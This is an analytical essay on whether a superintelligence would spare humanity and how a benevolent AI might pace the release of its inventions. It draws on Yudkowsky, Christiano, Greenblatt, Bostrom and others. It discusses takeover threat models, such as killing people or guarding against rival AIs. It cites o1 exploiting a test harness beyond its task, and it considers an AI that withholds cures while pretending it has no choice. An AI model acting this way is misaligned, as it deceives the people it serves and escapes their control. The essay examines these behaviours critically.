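In *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) answers people who think that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He accepts that sparing the Earth would take very little from an AI, but denies that this gives the AI a reason to do it. He imagines an AI building a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around the Sun that captures its light. Without a gap in the shell, the Earth would freeze. Leaving a gap would lose the AI 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sunlight. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can easily afford to.

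Commenters pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, enough for more than a million gifts of $77. Yudkowsky doesn't deny this. Arnault gives to causes he has chosen, and he would run out of money before paying for three billion different ones. His wealth doesn't help you unless he cares about you or your cause.

Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did care about people, it would need little energy to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive would need about 800 billion watts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. He and Nesov both think that an AI with no concern for humans would let them die, and that a small amount of the right concern would save them. They disagree about how likely that concern is.

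Yudkowsky also has to explain why an AI would want all the light. Plenty of people stop working once they have enough, and one of Nesov's readers asks why intelligence should mean wanting ever more when so many traditions of wisdom advise the opposite. Yudkowsky's simplest answer is that if OpenAI made an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another.

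He expects training on difficult problems to produce persistent AIs rather than contented ones. His example is OpenAI's o1. In 2024, OpenAI tested the model with a hacking exercise whose target had failed to start. The model found a weakness in the test system, started the target itself and made it print the answer.

This is a good argument against expecting every AI to be modest. It is weaker against the hope that the most powerful one will be, because a modest AI with a large enough lead could stop the others from taking the Sun. But it would then have to police them, so it could no longer withdraw from the world.

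### Very small amounts of kindness

Soares and Christiano argued in 2023 about whether an AI would care even slightly about people. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers an AI that is completely indifferent to them. He rejects the idea that the Sun's far greater energy would lead such an AI to ignore the Earth, since it could use both the Sun and the biosphere for fuel.

Christiano replied that complete indifference is the wrong case to study. He guessed that killing people would increase the AI's resources by somewhere between a billionth and a trillionth, so even a faint preference for or against human survival would matter more. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on aims that bring them no benefit, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they don't believe in. Christiano knew of no plausible account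 of AI psychology that would let us be confident an AI would care less than this about the civilisation that made it. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%, mainly because AIs might fight one another, kill people while seizing power, or have other plans for the Earth.

Soares agreed that an AI might well care a little about something like humans. But he expects it to prefer an improved version of them, which he doesn't count as human survival. Conservationists with unlimited power might treat nature the same way. Many would want to end the suffering of wild animals, but a forest where no animal was eaten would no longer be the forest they set out to save.

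Yudkowsky and Soares develop this point in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI that cared about "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish until someone wished for the end of humanity. It might enforce the values of the 2020s forever. It might count all animals as people, more or less equally, and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other animal. Or it might leave everyone in a simulation, where the first people to master the controls would rule the others until the stars died. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations rather than forecasts, and in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they call it overwhelmingly more likely that everyone dies.

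Much of this list assumes an AI that cares about humans without caring what they think of its plans. Joe Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* describes a different attitude, niceness, which involves giving some weight to what others want. If aliens don't want you to kill them, that alone is a reason not to. An AI that merely liked having humans around, as people like having songbirds in the garden, would have no reason to ask people whether they wanted to be improved. An AI with even a little niceness could ask, and most people would say no. It would still face hard cases, because people want incompatible things and some want dangerous ones.

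There is very little evidence about which attitude an AI would have. Humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, and they do show some respect for what weaker creatures want. AI companies also train their systems on human writing and reward them for pleasing people, though an AI could learn to please people without respecting them. Christiano's figures make it hard to be nearly certain of extinction. They give much less reason to expect a good reserve, because an AI with only a little goodwill would be tempted to provide whichever kind uses the fewest resources.

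In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that sparing people would delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of its eventual resources. Preserving the whole Earth would take the most. Keeping people in shelters while the oceans boiled would take less, and keeping them only as uploads would take less again, perhaps a trillionth. Greenblatt counts uploading as death if the person would not have agreed to it on reflection.

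Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that AIs would have at least a small motive to spare people, but sees a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough. The AI might be too impatient to wait a month, or it might be racing other AIs and unable to risk the delay. It might also never get around to such a low priority, as often happens in human organisations. Together, these figures give a roughly 70% chance that slight goodwill exists and is enough. Greenblatt then allows for stronger motives, deaths during the takeover and AIs that actively want people dead. If misaligned AIs seize power, he expects about half of all people to die and sees a 25% chance of extinction.

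Two AIs that both care a little about humans could also differ widely in how much they would give up to save them. A comment on Greenblatt's notes describes a hypothetical AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. Eight billion deaths would count as much as losing eight million stars, so this AI would never kill everyone to get the Sun. But a large galaxy has about a hundred billion stars. If the AI lost one such galaxy for every three years of delay, it would wait only about two hours to save humanity. An AI willing to give up a billionth of everything it could reach would give up four galaxies, and so would wait twelve years. Greenblatt estimates a delay of up to a month, which only the second AI would accept.

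Aliens could also give an AI a reason to keep humans alive. Greenblatt suggests that alien civilisations might pay it to do so, and one of Nesov's readers thinks that an AI might spare humans to show future trading partners that it could be trusted. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. Those people might wake up billions of years later in an alien zoo. All these possibilities depend on aliens that nobody has detected, so they are a weak reason for optimism.

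### Wildlife and isolated peoples

These arguments often draw on how humans treat those weaker than themselves, and much of that record is discouraging. Species that live alongside a far more intelligent one have often survived only because the stronger species allowed it. Farm animals live because they are useful, and many wild animals survive only in parks or in places that nobody wanted. Rats and pigeons are exceptions, and they do well because wiping them out would take more effort than it is worth. Wiping out humans would probably not be so hard for a superintelligence.

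Some commenters on Yudkowsky's essay see more hope in a comparison with national parks. One argues that the Earth's share of the planets' total mass is no larger than parks' share of the Earth's land. This is correct, as the Earth has only about 0.2% of that mass. Another commenter replied that land should be weighted by what it could produce. People usually put national parks on mountains and in deserts, not in the middle of cities. An AI's first factories and data centres would all be on the Earth, so the Earth would be its most valuable site for a while. If the comparison holds, people would be in most danger early on, before the AI had built much elsewhere.

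Isolated peoples are a closer match than wildlife, because they can object. India forbids anyone to approach North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants reject contact with outsiders. In 2018 they killed an American missionary who had landed there illegally, and India did not retaliate. The islanders have about as much autonomy as a reserve can give, though they go without modern medicine. But the island is small and has little that India wants. Brazilian law protects Indigenous reserves in the Amazon, but the government has often failed to stop its own citizens from mining gold there illegally. The miners have repeatedly invaded the reserves and brought mercury and malaria with them.

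A single superintelligence would have no citizens to control, so it could probably keep its promises better than Brazil has. Many competing AIs might not, which is the same danger as Greenblatt's industrial race. An AI would also have less to lose by keeping its promises. It would give up less than a billionth of what it could have, whereas farmers who clear a forest may need the land to feed their families. For both reasons, humans could hope for better treatment than they have given others.

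Other differences count against humans. Indian officials and the islanders belong to the same species, and an official can imagine having been born on the island. An AI could know everything about human life from books and still feel no such kinship. Conservation also usually aims to save species rather than individuals. Rangers shoot deer to protect a forest as part of their job. An AI that wanted to conserve humanity might consider ten thousand of today's eight billion people enough.

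### The next superintelligence

Unlike wild animals, which can't build a rival to the human race, humans who had built one superintelligence could probably build another. Soares gives this as a separate reason for even an indifferent AI to kill everyone. People alone might not threaten it, but their next superintelligence could. He thinks the AI would find it easier to get rid of people than to protect everything it built from whatever they made next.

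This problem is worse in Yudkowsky's example of the AI in the woods. If an AI left quietly for another star, its developers would lose an expensive product but keep their computers, staff and customers. They would probably start again within days. The first AI's lead might not protect it for long. Nesov expects superintelligences to reach technological maturity much faster than they spread through space, and after that neither side has better technology. The newcomer would begin with fewer resources, but it would have the Sun if the first AI had left it behind. An AI ten light years away would not learn of its rival for ten years.

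A departing AI would therefore have good reason to leave a guard. Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman both think this would take few resources. In the discussion under Soares's essay, Christiano writes that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to less than one in a billion. Shulman argues that several superintelligent AI police for every human would not need much energy compared with what human bodies use. Even if the guard used ten kilowatts for each person, a hundred times what a body needs, the total for eight billion people would be 80 trillion watts. That is several times humanity's present energy use, but only about two parts in ten trillion of the Sun's output.

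If these estimates are right, a secure superintelligence would not have to kill people to prevent a second one. Soares could still be right that killing them would take fewer resources, but the difference would be so small that even slight goodwill should outweigh it. The guard could also look after people by running their habitat and keeping the AI's own factories away from it.

But an AI that leaves a guard behind has not left people alone. For as long as humans existed, the guard would have to watch anyone with enough computing power to train an AI, and perhaps anyone trying to enhance a human brain, because a single successful laboratory could create a rival. Tegmark's gatekeeper is similar in that it interferes only to prevent a rival. How much freedom people lost would depend on how precise the guard was. A crude one might ban advanced computers altogether, while a very capable one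 could allow nearly all research and step in only at the last stage. Shulman thinks an AI could avoid holding humans to a low level of technology while giving up little, even if they got only a small share of resources. That small share would still limit how far they could grow.

In *Her*, the AIs leave completely and don't come back. That would require either an AI that didn't care about rivals or humans who had permanently given up building them, and neither seems likely. Even if one AI didn't care what happened after it left, people could keep building others until they made one that did.

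The most dangerous time for humans would probably be before any departure, while the AI was still too weak to protect them easily. Christiano thinks that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, but that a very powerful AI would gain almost nothing by it. An AI might therefore kill people while they still threatened it, even if it would later have protected them with almost no effort.

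## Why a benevolent AI might release its advances gradually

A superintelligence that stayed with people and cared about them might know how to cure most diseases, stop ageing and make energy almost free. It might still have reasons to hold back some of these advances after they were ready, although holding back any of them seems cruel while people it could save are dying.

### Forced delay and chosen delay

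As Kelly pointed out, even a superintelligence would have to wait for some experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, predicts that this will slow particle physics and drug development more than mathematics, computer science and computational biology, where much of the progress can come from reasoning and simulation. Factories would also need time to make billions of doses of a new drug, and regulators, parliaments and courts mostly follow their own schedules.

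Suppose an AI designs a malaria vaccine in an afternoon. Trials take two years, building the factories takes a year, and health ministries need another year to approve and distribute the vaccine. The AI didn't choose those four years of delay, but if it chose to withhold the finished vaccine for another ten, it would owe people an explanation.

In practice, forced and chosen delay would be harder to tell apart. The AI could shorten the fourth year by overruling the ministries, so waiting for them is also a choice, though one that respects people's autonomy. Outsiders might also be unable to tell which kind of delay they were seeing. An AI that blamed a delay on unfinished trials might have worked out the results years earlier.

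A benevolent AI would be justified in holding back an advance if releasing it before people were ready would harm them, if the AI could predict that harm and recognize when they had become ready, and if waiting would prevent more harm than it caused. These conditions have to hold for each advance separately, so they can't justify slow release as a general policy.

### Inventions that nobody can take back

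Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. Once a ball has been drawn, nobody can put it back.

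Bostrom's main example begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Atomic bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass had been enough. A clever science student could then have destroyed a city. Hardly anyone would want to, but if one person in ten million did, that would be 800 of today's eight billion people.

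Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, nobody can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

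A technology could also be devastating without being easy to use. If submarines became easy to track, a nuclear power might be able to destroy all its enemy's missiles in one attack, and each side would have a strong reason to strike first. Millions of people might be tempted to use some cheap industrial process that did slight damage each time but added up to a catastrophe, like a much worse version of global warming. The danger might also be hidden. In 1954 American scientists expected their Castle Bravo bomb to yield six megatons, but it yielded fifteen because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing.

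A superintelligence could often prevent accidents like Castle Bravo by pointing out the mistake, without withholding anything. Explanation would not help with the submarines, because both sides would already understand the advantage of striking first. Humans make discoveries one at a time and can't tell beforehand which will be dangerous. An AI could check each discovery before releasing it, but if it published everything it knew, it would release the dangerous ones along with the rest.

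Bostrom points out that a vulnerability closes once people can afford adequate protection, which is a good reason for the AI to release defences before dangerous knowledge. It could distribute broad vaccines and better air filters before explaining how to build new viruses, and the delay would need to last only until those defences were in place.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is a weaker reason to withhold technology permanently than to delay it, because an AI able to control what people received might also be able to catch anyone who misused it. Bostrom's remedies are to make policing and global governance far more effective. Some people might prefer to use a dangerous machine under surveillance, while others would rather do without it.

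### Too many changes at once

An advance that is safe on its own might still do harm if it arrived with hundreds of others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which everything people discovered and invented in the century after 1925 arrives within ten years. In this scenario, astronauts walk on the Moon in 1929, and the first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if those involved had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a very different and much riskier course.

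If human thought sped up as well, the same history would happen faster. The danger comes from people thinking and talking at their old speed while technology advances much faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares this to living through the century as it actually happened, but being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The paper recommends preparing for fast progress, but does not conclude that it would be worse than progress at the usual rate. Superintelligent advisers could improve people's decisions, although they couldn't speed up human brains or election calendars. An AI could also release tools for negotiation and group decision-making before anything disruptive, so that people became ready for the rest sooner. Much of what it could give, such as a better treatment for migraine, would hardly be disruptive and wouldn't take up a president's time.

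### The steel axes

Useful gifts can also upset relations among the people who receive them. The classic account is *Steel axes for stone-age Australians* (Sharp, 1952). Between 1933 and 1935 the anthropologist Lauriston Sharp spent 29 months among Aboriginal groups on the Cape York Peninsula in Queensland, including the Yir Yoront. Steel axes, most of them from a mission, were replacing the stone axes these groups made themselves.

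Taylor (1984), in *Of acts and axes*, describes what Sharp observed. The stone for the axes came from quarries about 650 kilometres to the south. Men traded spears barbed with stingray spines for it, and much of this trade happened at large ceremonies. Older men made and owned all the axes. Women, children and young men had to borrow one from an older male relative each time they needed it, and this borrowing helped to maintain everyone's rank.

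Steel axes were better tools and caused no practical difficulty. But the missionaries sold them, paid them as wages and gave them to anyone they thought deserving, including women and children. The older men distrusted the missionaries and often got none, so some had to borrow axes from women or younger men. Trading partnerships fell into disarray, and men had less reason to attend the ceremonies. The missionaries also gained more control over whole groups than any local leader had had. People had a myth that assigned the stone axe to one clan but none that explained the steel axe. Sharp predicted that as more European goods arrived, people would abandon their entire belief system.

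John Taylor began fieldwork in 1968 at the Edward River settlement, where some of the people Sharp had studied were living. In *Goods and Gods*, Taylor reports that adults and children could name their main totems without hesitation. People had added a few sentences to an old myth about a fire to explain the origin of white people and everyone else, and they had developed a new ceremony for reopening a house after a death. Men still owned the axes, and women still had to borrow them. Taylor thinks Sharp had seen a short-lived disturbance, while people worked out how to get a regular supply of European goods. By 1988 the settlement had serious problems with alcohol and violence, but Taylor does not trace them to the axes.

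The case of the steel axes is weak evidence for slow release. The axes came with missionaries, cattle stations and colonial rule, so nobody can isolate their effect, and nobody tried introducing them more slowly. The harm also fell mainly on older men, while Sharp saw that women and young men gained a new sense of freedom. An AI that held back steel axes until the whole society was comfortable with them would have protected the old men's privileges.

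Control over the supply may matter more than speed. The Siane people of the New Guinea Highlands used only stone tools in 1933 and replaced them all with steel over the next twenty years. Salisbury-Rowswell, in *Economic change among the Siane tribes of New Guinea*, writes that Europeans had no direct effect on Siane life until 1945. From 1933 to 1945, the Siane's own values and exchange relationships determined how their economy changed. By contrast, the people Sharp studied relied on missionaries for most of their axes. A superintelligence that released its advances in stages would be in the missionaries' position, and a slower schedule would keep people dependent on it for longer.

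### What people would want if they knew more

An AI could probably have foreseen that steel axes would free women from borrowing axes. It would still have had to judge whether this was a harm, and the Yir Yoront would have disagreed among themselves about that. A benevolent AI needs some standard for such cases beyond its own opinion.

One candidate is extrapolated volition, which is what people would want if they knew more, thought better and had matured further. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces it with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would grant his request without helping him, because he would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.

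Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligence should act on the extrapolated wishes of humanity as a whole, wherever enough people's wishes agreed. The extrapolation would account for how people would influence one another as they matured. An AI following this proposal would release the advances people would ask for if they understood the consequences, and hold back those they would predictably regret.

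He also gave three reasons the procedure might give no clear answer: a person's future wishes may be unpredictable ("spread"), may contradict one another ("muddle"), or may be so far from the person's present views that nobody could explain them to that person ("distance").

A drug that removed the need for sleep could raise all these problems at once. A student might or might not want it, depending on which career she happened to choose. She might resent the long nights if she took it, or envy colleagues who took it if she didn't. After a century on the drug, she might value it for reasons that would mean nothing to her today.

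Combining the wishes of eight billion people makes this harder. Yudkowsky did not want a simple majority vote, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. That seems right if the 10% are dying and the 60% are slightly uneasy about the cure. But somebody has to decide how to weigh the strength of a preference against the number of people who hold it, and different choices would produce different release schedules.

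The AI's first release would also change what people later wanted. Suppose it could start with a way to improve memory or a way to calm anger. Fifty years later, people with excellent memories might want different things from people who rarely lost their temper, and each population might be glad of the gift it received first. If each order of release produces people who approve of it, asking what people would want on reflection can't settle which order to choose. Yudkowsky's partial answer was that the AI should keep options open wherever humanity's course depends on decisions people have not yet made. He thought that if the AI's extrapolation of what people would want became too chaotic, it should leave the problem unresolved or shut itself down rather than guess.

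But leaving a problem pending does harm if people die in the meantime. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be slow to act on what our far-future selves would want, but quick to heed their objections. For example, if there was an 80% chance that they would treasure cheesecake for reasons we couldn't understand, he would not have the AI fill our lives with it, but he would probably have it stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we had.

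Yudkowsky made the veto easy only where it rules out a narrow range of futures, so this favours withholding less than it seems to. Suppressing the recipe for one deadly virus meets that condition. Keeping a cure for ageing from everyone for a century would rule out every future in which most people alive today survive, so it should require much wider agreement.

### The cost of a year's delay

About 60 million people die each year, out of a population of about eight billion. If an AI could prevent every death but waited a year, 60 million people, or 0.75% of everyone alive, would die during the delay. Counting only people now alive, the delay would have to cut the risk of killing all eight billion by 0.75 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) uses 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year, which raises the threshold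 slightly.

The threshold is much lower if the AI could prevent only some deaths, or if the loss of future generations counts as part of the harm of extinction. In general, the required cut in risk is

r = pD/(N + F)

where p is the share of deaths that the AI could prevent, D is the number of deaths each year, N is the number of people alive and F is the number of future people whom extinction would prevent from existing. The formula gives everyone's life equal weight. The table shows r in percentage points for several illustrative values.

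| Share of deaths the AI could prevent | Only people now alive count | 80 billion future people also count | 8 trillion future people also count |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.75 | 0.068 | 0.00075 |
| Half | 0.375 | 0.034 | 0.00037 |
| A tenth | 0.075 | 0.0068 | 0.000075 |

Somebody who counts trillions of future people will therefore accept much longer delays for tiny improvements in safety than somebody who counts only the living. Philosophers disagree about whether people who might never exist should count at all.

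Counting years of life instead of lives can also lower the threshold. If the AI's medicine gave each person it saved an average of ten more years, while extinction would take forty years from everyone, the threshold would fall from 0.75 to about 0.19. If the medicine ended ageing, a person would lose about as many years by dying without it as by dying in the extinction, so the threshold would return to roughly 0.75.

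Each additional year of waiting has to pass the same test. Suppose releasing a technology today would carry a 10% risk of killing everyone, and each year of preparation removed a fifth of the remaining risk. The first year would cut the risk by 2 percentage points and the fifth by 0.82, so both would be worth waiting for. The sixth would cut it by only 0.66, which would not justify the wait.

Bostrom finds similar delays in a model of when to launch superintelligence itself, based only on the interests of people now alive. Unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly, the best delay is usually under ten years. An earlier launch is better if safety progress is very fast, because the danger is soon gone, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide when to have a risky operation.

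In the simplest version of his model, the only choice is whether to launch now or never. People can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence. With it, they could have a healthy 20-year-old's risk of death indefinitely, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so under this model launching is the better choice at any risk below about 97%.

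In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls this kind of argument for rushing abhorrent. The same arithmetic would justify a treatment that killed 97 of every 100 people and gave the other three 1,400 years each, since the average would be 42 years. Hardly anyone would agree to give that treatment to a whole population. Average life expectancy is not all that matters, but delay would still cause deaths.

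People of different ages would also want different schedules. Someone who cared only about their own survival would accept another year's delay only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than their chance of dying that year. Bostrom puts that chance at 0.05% to 0.08% for a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. It is around 15% for a ninety-year-old.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) suggest in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that people who care little about the distant future might want to postpone superintelligence until they are close to death, because its arrival could be briefly dangerous.

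The calculation also makes some delays very hard to defend. Holding back a heart drug that nobody could turn into a weapon would let people die without reducing any risk, so a benevolent AI should release it as soon as it was ready. The decision is harder when a cure relies on dangerous knowledge. If the method for repairing a patient's genes could also produce a deadly virus, the AI could supply the treatment and keep the method to itself. This would save most of the patients and avoid most of the danger, but people would need the AI for every dose.

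### Four rules for releasing advances

An AI that released all its advances at once would give up control over the timetable, and it would save the most lives if none of them proved catastrophic. But a single technology capable of devastating civilization would be enough to wipe out that benefit, and the AI couldn't take it back. Whoever mastered the new technologies first could also use them against everyone else.

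Releasing advances on request would let people set their own pace, although they couldn't request what they had never imagined. This approach works well for advances that mainly affect the person asking, such as a cure for arthritis, but badly for weapons, because the victims didn't ask for them. A government that feared its neighbour might also request a first-strike technology simply because the neighbour could request it too.

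Requests can be dangerous even to the person who makes them. Yudkowsky holds that a human helper should accept a person's decision once that person has heard the argument and still disagrees. But he sees little moral difference between shooting someone and giving them a genie that warns them about a deadly wish and then grants it. An AI that followed this view would have to refuse some requests, so it would again have to decide what people were ready for.

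Collective consent protects people from one another's requests, but it is as slow as human politics. Up to 60 million people would die during each year of negotiation over a cure for all fatal diseases. If everyone had to agree, one person could block the cure, and even under majority rule, healthy young voters could outvote the dying. It would make more sense to ask only the people an advance would affect. A patient could decide about a pill, a town about a new kind of power station, and the whole world about anything that could kill people everywhere.

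A different rule limits the kind of help rather than its timing. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky worries about help so complete that people's own choices no longer make any difference. In his example, an AI wants you to have at least $1,000,000, predicts that you will earn $999,750, and gives you the missing $250. Although you seem to have done nearly all the work, the AI would have given you the whole million if it had predicted that you would do nothing.

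Now suppose the AI gives you a million dollars as a general policy, and you then earn your $999,750. This gift is four thousand times as large, yet it interferes less with your life, because every dollar you earn makes you a dollar richer. The example raises a problem for gradual release. An AI that kept adjusting its schedule to how people behaved, so that history always turned out as it had planned, would leave them less say over the future than one that made a few large gifts and then stopped. But an AI has to watch how people behave if it is to wait until they are ready.

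Yudkowsky suggests giving people a world that runs on better rules, stable and simple enough for them to understand and use for their own purposes. People learn how gravity works and build aeroplanes accordingly, rather than praying to gravity to spare them. Similarly, courts follow precedent so that people can plan their lives around predictable laws. One of his readers objected that the rules people would most want might be too complicated to work like gravity. For instance, a rule that prevented cruelty but allowed surgery would need something intelligent to apply it.

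*Free to Optimize* also warns that people might stop trying if they knew the AI would always rescue them, as some children with large trust funds do. *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?* likewise argues that an AI could destroy much of what makes life worthwhile by aggressively solving everyone's problems. But these concerns are a poor reason to let people go on dying of cancer. In the dialogue about the million dollars, the speaker who most values his own effort says he wouldn't care who cured cancer so long as somebody did. Leaving people to solve their own problems makes more sense for careers, friendships and politics than for fatal diseases.

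### The AI nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed in 2012 that humanity consider building an "AI nanny" only somewhat more intelligent than people. It would use worldwide surveillance to stop anyone from developing dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI, until humanity understood them better. It would also try to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity. Goertzel wanted it to avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them, and to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

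Ending most deaths early would make the rest of the wait much less harmful. If the nanny reduced annual deaths from 60 million to one million, another year's delay would be justified if it cut extinction risk by more than about 0.0125 percentage points, rather than 0.75. Two centuries of caution would then look far more reasonable. Goertzel's proposal is therefore a good example of releasing cures quickly and dangerous inventions slowly.

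The nanny would still have to judge when people were ready, and keep its original goals for two centuries while watching every laboratory in the world. The deadline would prevent it from ruling forever, but might expire before anyone had learned how to build a safe successor. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a more limited version. It might be better, they write, if some actor gained a large enough lead to stabilise the world when catastrophe threatened, either by taking control of a dangerous technology or by monitoring for attempts to use it. That actor would need its full powers only in an emergency, but it would be hard to stop it from using them at other times.

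### Agreeing to a schedule without seeing it

People sometimes agree to be kept ignorant. Patients in a drug trial accept that they won't know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, and most citizens accept that their government keeps military secrets. Both groups know that someone is withholding information from them, roughly what it concerns, and why. The patients can also leave the trial, and the citizens can vote the government out.

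An AI could ask for consent on similar terms. It might announce that it withholds anything that would let a small group kill a million people, and publish a yearly estimate of how many deaths this policy causes. Every few years people could vote on whether to keep the policy, knowing the rule and the estimated deaths but not what was being withheld. They could not consent to the schedule if they didn't know that the AI was withholding anything.

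Szilard's position in Bostrom's story shows why the AI might be unable to say more. He can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. Even if he announced only that people could make a bomb from household materials, thousands would start looking for the method.

This justifies silence about black balls, but not about a finished cure for ageing, because nobody could hurt anyone just by knowing the cure existed. If the AI hid it, the most likely reason would be that people would demand it, and avoiding their objections this way is very different from getting their consent.

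Voters would also have to trust the AI's figures. One check would be to show the whole list to a few hundred randomly chosen volunteers, who would then live apart from everyone else and report only whether they approved. But they might not understand what they saw, and a superintelligence could probably persuade them of almost anything.

The AI might reply that it doesn't need a vote because it knows people would agree if they were fully informed. A surgeon can rely on this reasoning with an unconscious patient, who can't answer. The argument is much less convincing when eight billion people are awake and the AI could at least ask them about the general rule.

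The worst case would be an AI that chose to delay but pretended it had no choice. *Free to Optimize* considers an AI that pretends it won't rescue people, so that they keep relying on their own strength, and then rescues them anyway. Yudkowsky objects that people may want to actually steer their own lives, not merely believe that they do. The same objection applies to an AI that says a vaccine is still in trials when it already has doses in a warehouse, because people who don't know the vaccine is ready can't ask for it. The AI might admit the truth a century later and ask whether it had chosen well, but it couldn't ask the people who had died waiting.

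## How much humans could understand and ask for

People might not be able to understand an AI's work even if it hid nothing. Suppose it publishes the design of a machine that removes carbon dioxide from the air at almost no cost. People could use the machine once someone showed them how to turn it on. To understand it, they would have to know why it works, well enough to repair it and predict what else it might do. Human engineers would have needed a further ability to invent it without help.

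People often use things they don't understand, and understand things they couldn't have invented. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, but researchers still disagree about how the drugs cause unconsciousness. Most students who pass a calculus course could never have invented calculus.

Being able to use a technology matters most for people's welfare, since a vaccine protects people who have never heard of antibodies. Autonomy depends more on understanding, because people who don't know what a machine might do can't decide sensibly whether to switch it on. Whether people could have discovered a technology themselves mainly affects their status.

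### Scientists who only interpret

Ted Chiang's short story *Catching crumbs from the table*, published in *Nature* in June 2000, imagines people who can use a great deal of science but understand very little of it. It is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. "Metahumans", who had brain-altering gene therapy before birth, now do the science. They share their findings by a direct neural transfer that ordinary brains can't receive, and the journals print translations that puzzle even the most brilliant human readers.

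Some human scientists have left the field. The rest practise hermeneutics, the interpretation of metahuman work. Some decipher publications, and experiments have confirmed one reading of ten-year-old papers on the genetics of tissue matching. Others take metahuman devices apart to learn the physics behind them. A third group uses a portable neutrino detector to observe metahuman laboratories from a distance, including a collider under the Gobi Desert. The detector is also a metahuman device, and humans still don't know how it works.

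Critics in the story compare this to Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when they could already get European steel. The editorial replies that humans are not competing with metahumans and may notice uses that metahumans overlook. Its example is a therapy that would let ordinary adults upgrade their minds gradually, which might never occur to metahumans because they don't need it. People who understood little could therefore still ask useful questions. This is plausible if the superior minds are busy with their own concerns, but a superintelligence that studied human needs closely would probably think of the therapy before anyone asked.

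In *Science as Hermeneutics*, a particle physicist who blogs at 4gravitons finds Chiang's story oddly familiar. Physicists can calculate how likely particles are to collide in various ways with Feynman diagrams, a reliable but slow method. The blogger does the slow calculations, looks for patterns in the answers and turns them into shortcuts. This is interpretation, because every pattern was already implicit in the diagrams, but it is also ordinary research. Unlike physicists, who invented Feynman diagrams and know the rules behind them, Chiang's scientists have to interpret results without knowing the rules.

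### Humans who serve ants

The gap could be much wider than the one between Chiang's humans and metahumans. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer points out that nobody can illustrate such a gap directly, because a human can't give an example of an option that no human could have dreamed of. So in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* he imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and writes seven short memoirs by those humans. Serving the ants means doing what they want, as they understand it, which may differ from what a kind biologist would think good for them.

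In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears. They do these jobs well and think about nothing else. When a disease starts killing the colonies, they have no theory of infection and carry on as before.

The humans in the second memoir have more freedom, and killing anteaters gives them deep satisfaction. They breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land, drop them beside the ant colonies and spear them at once. Now and then an anteater eats a lot of ants before it is killed. The ants could not have foreseen this, and they couldn't grasp the idea of an anteater farm even if someone tried to explain it. Conitzer contrasts this with the familiar story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, where people can at least see what went wrong.

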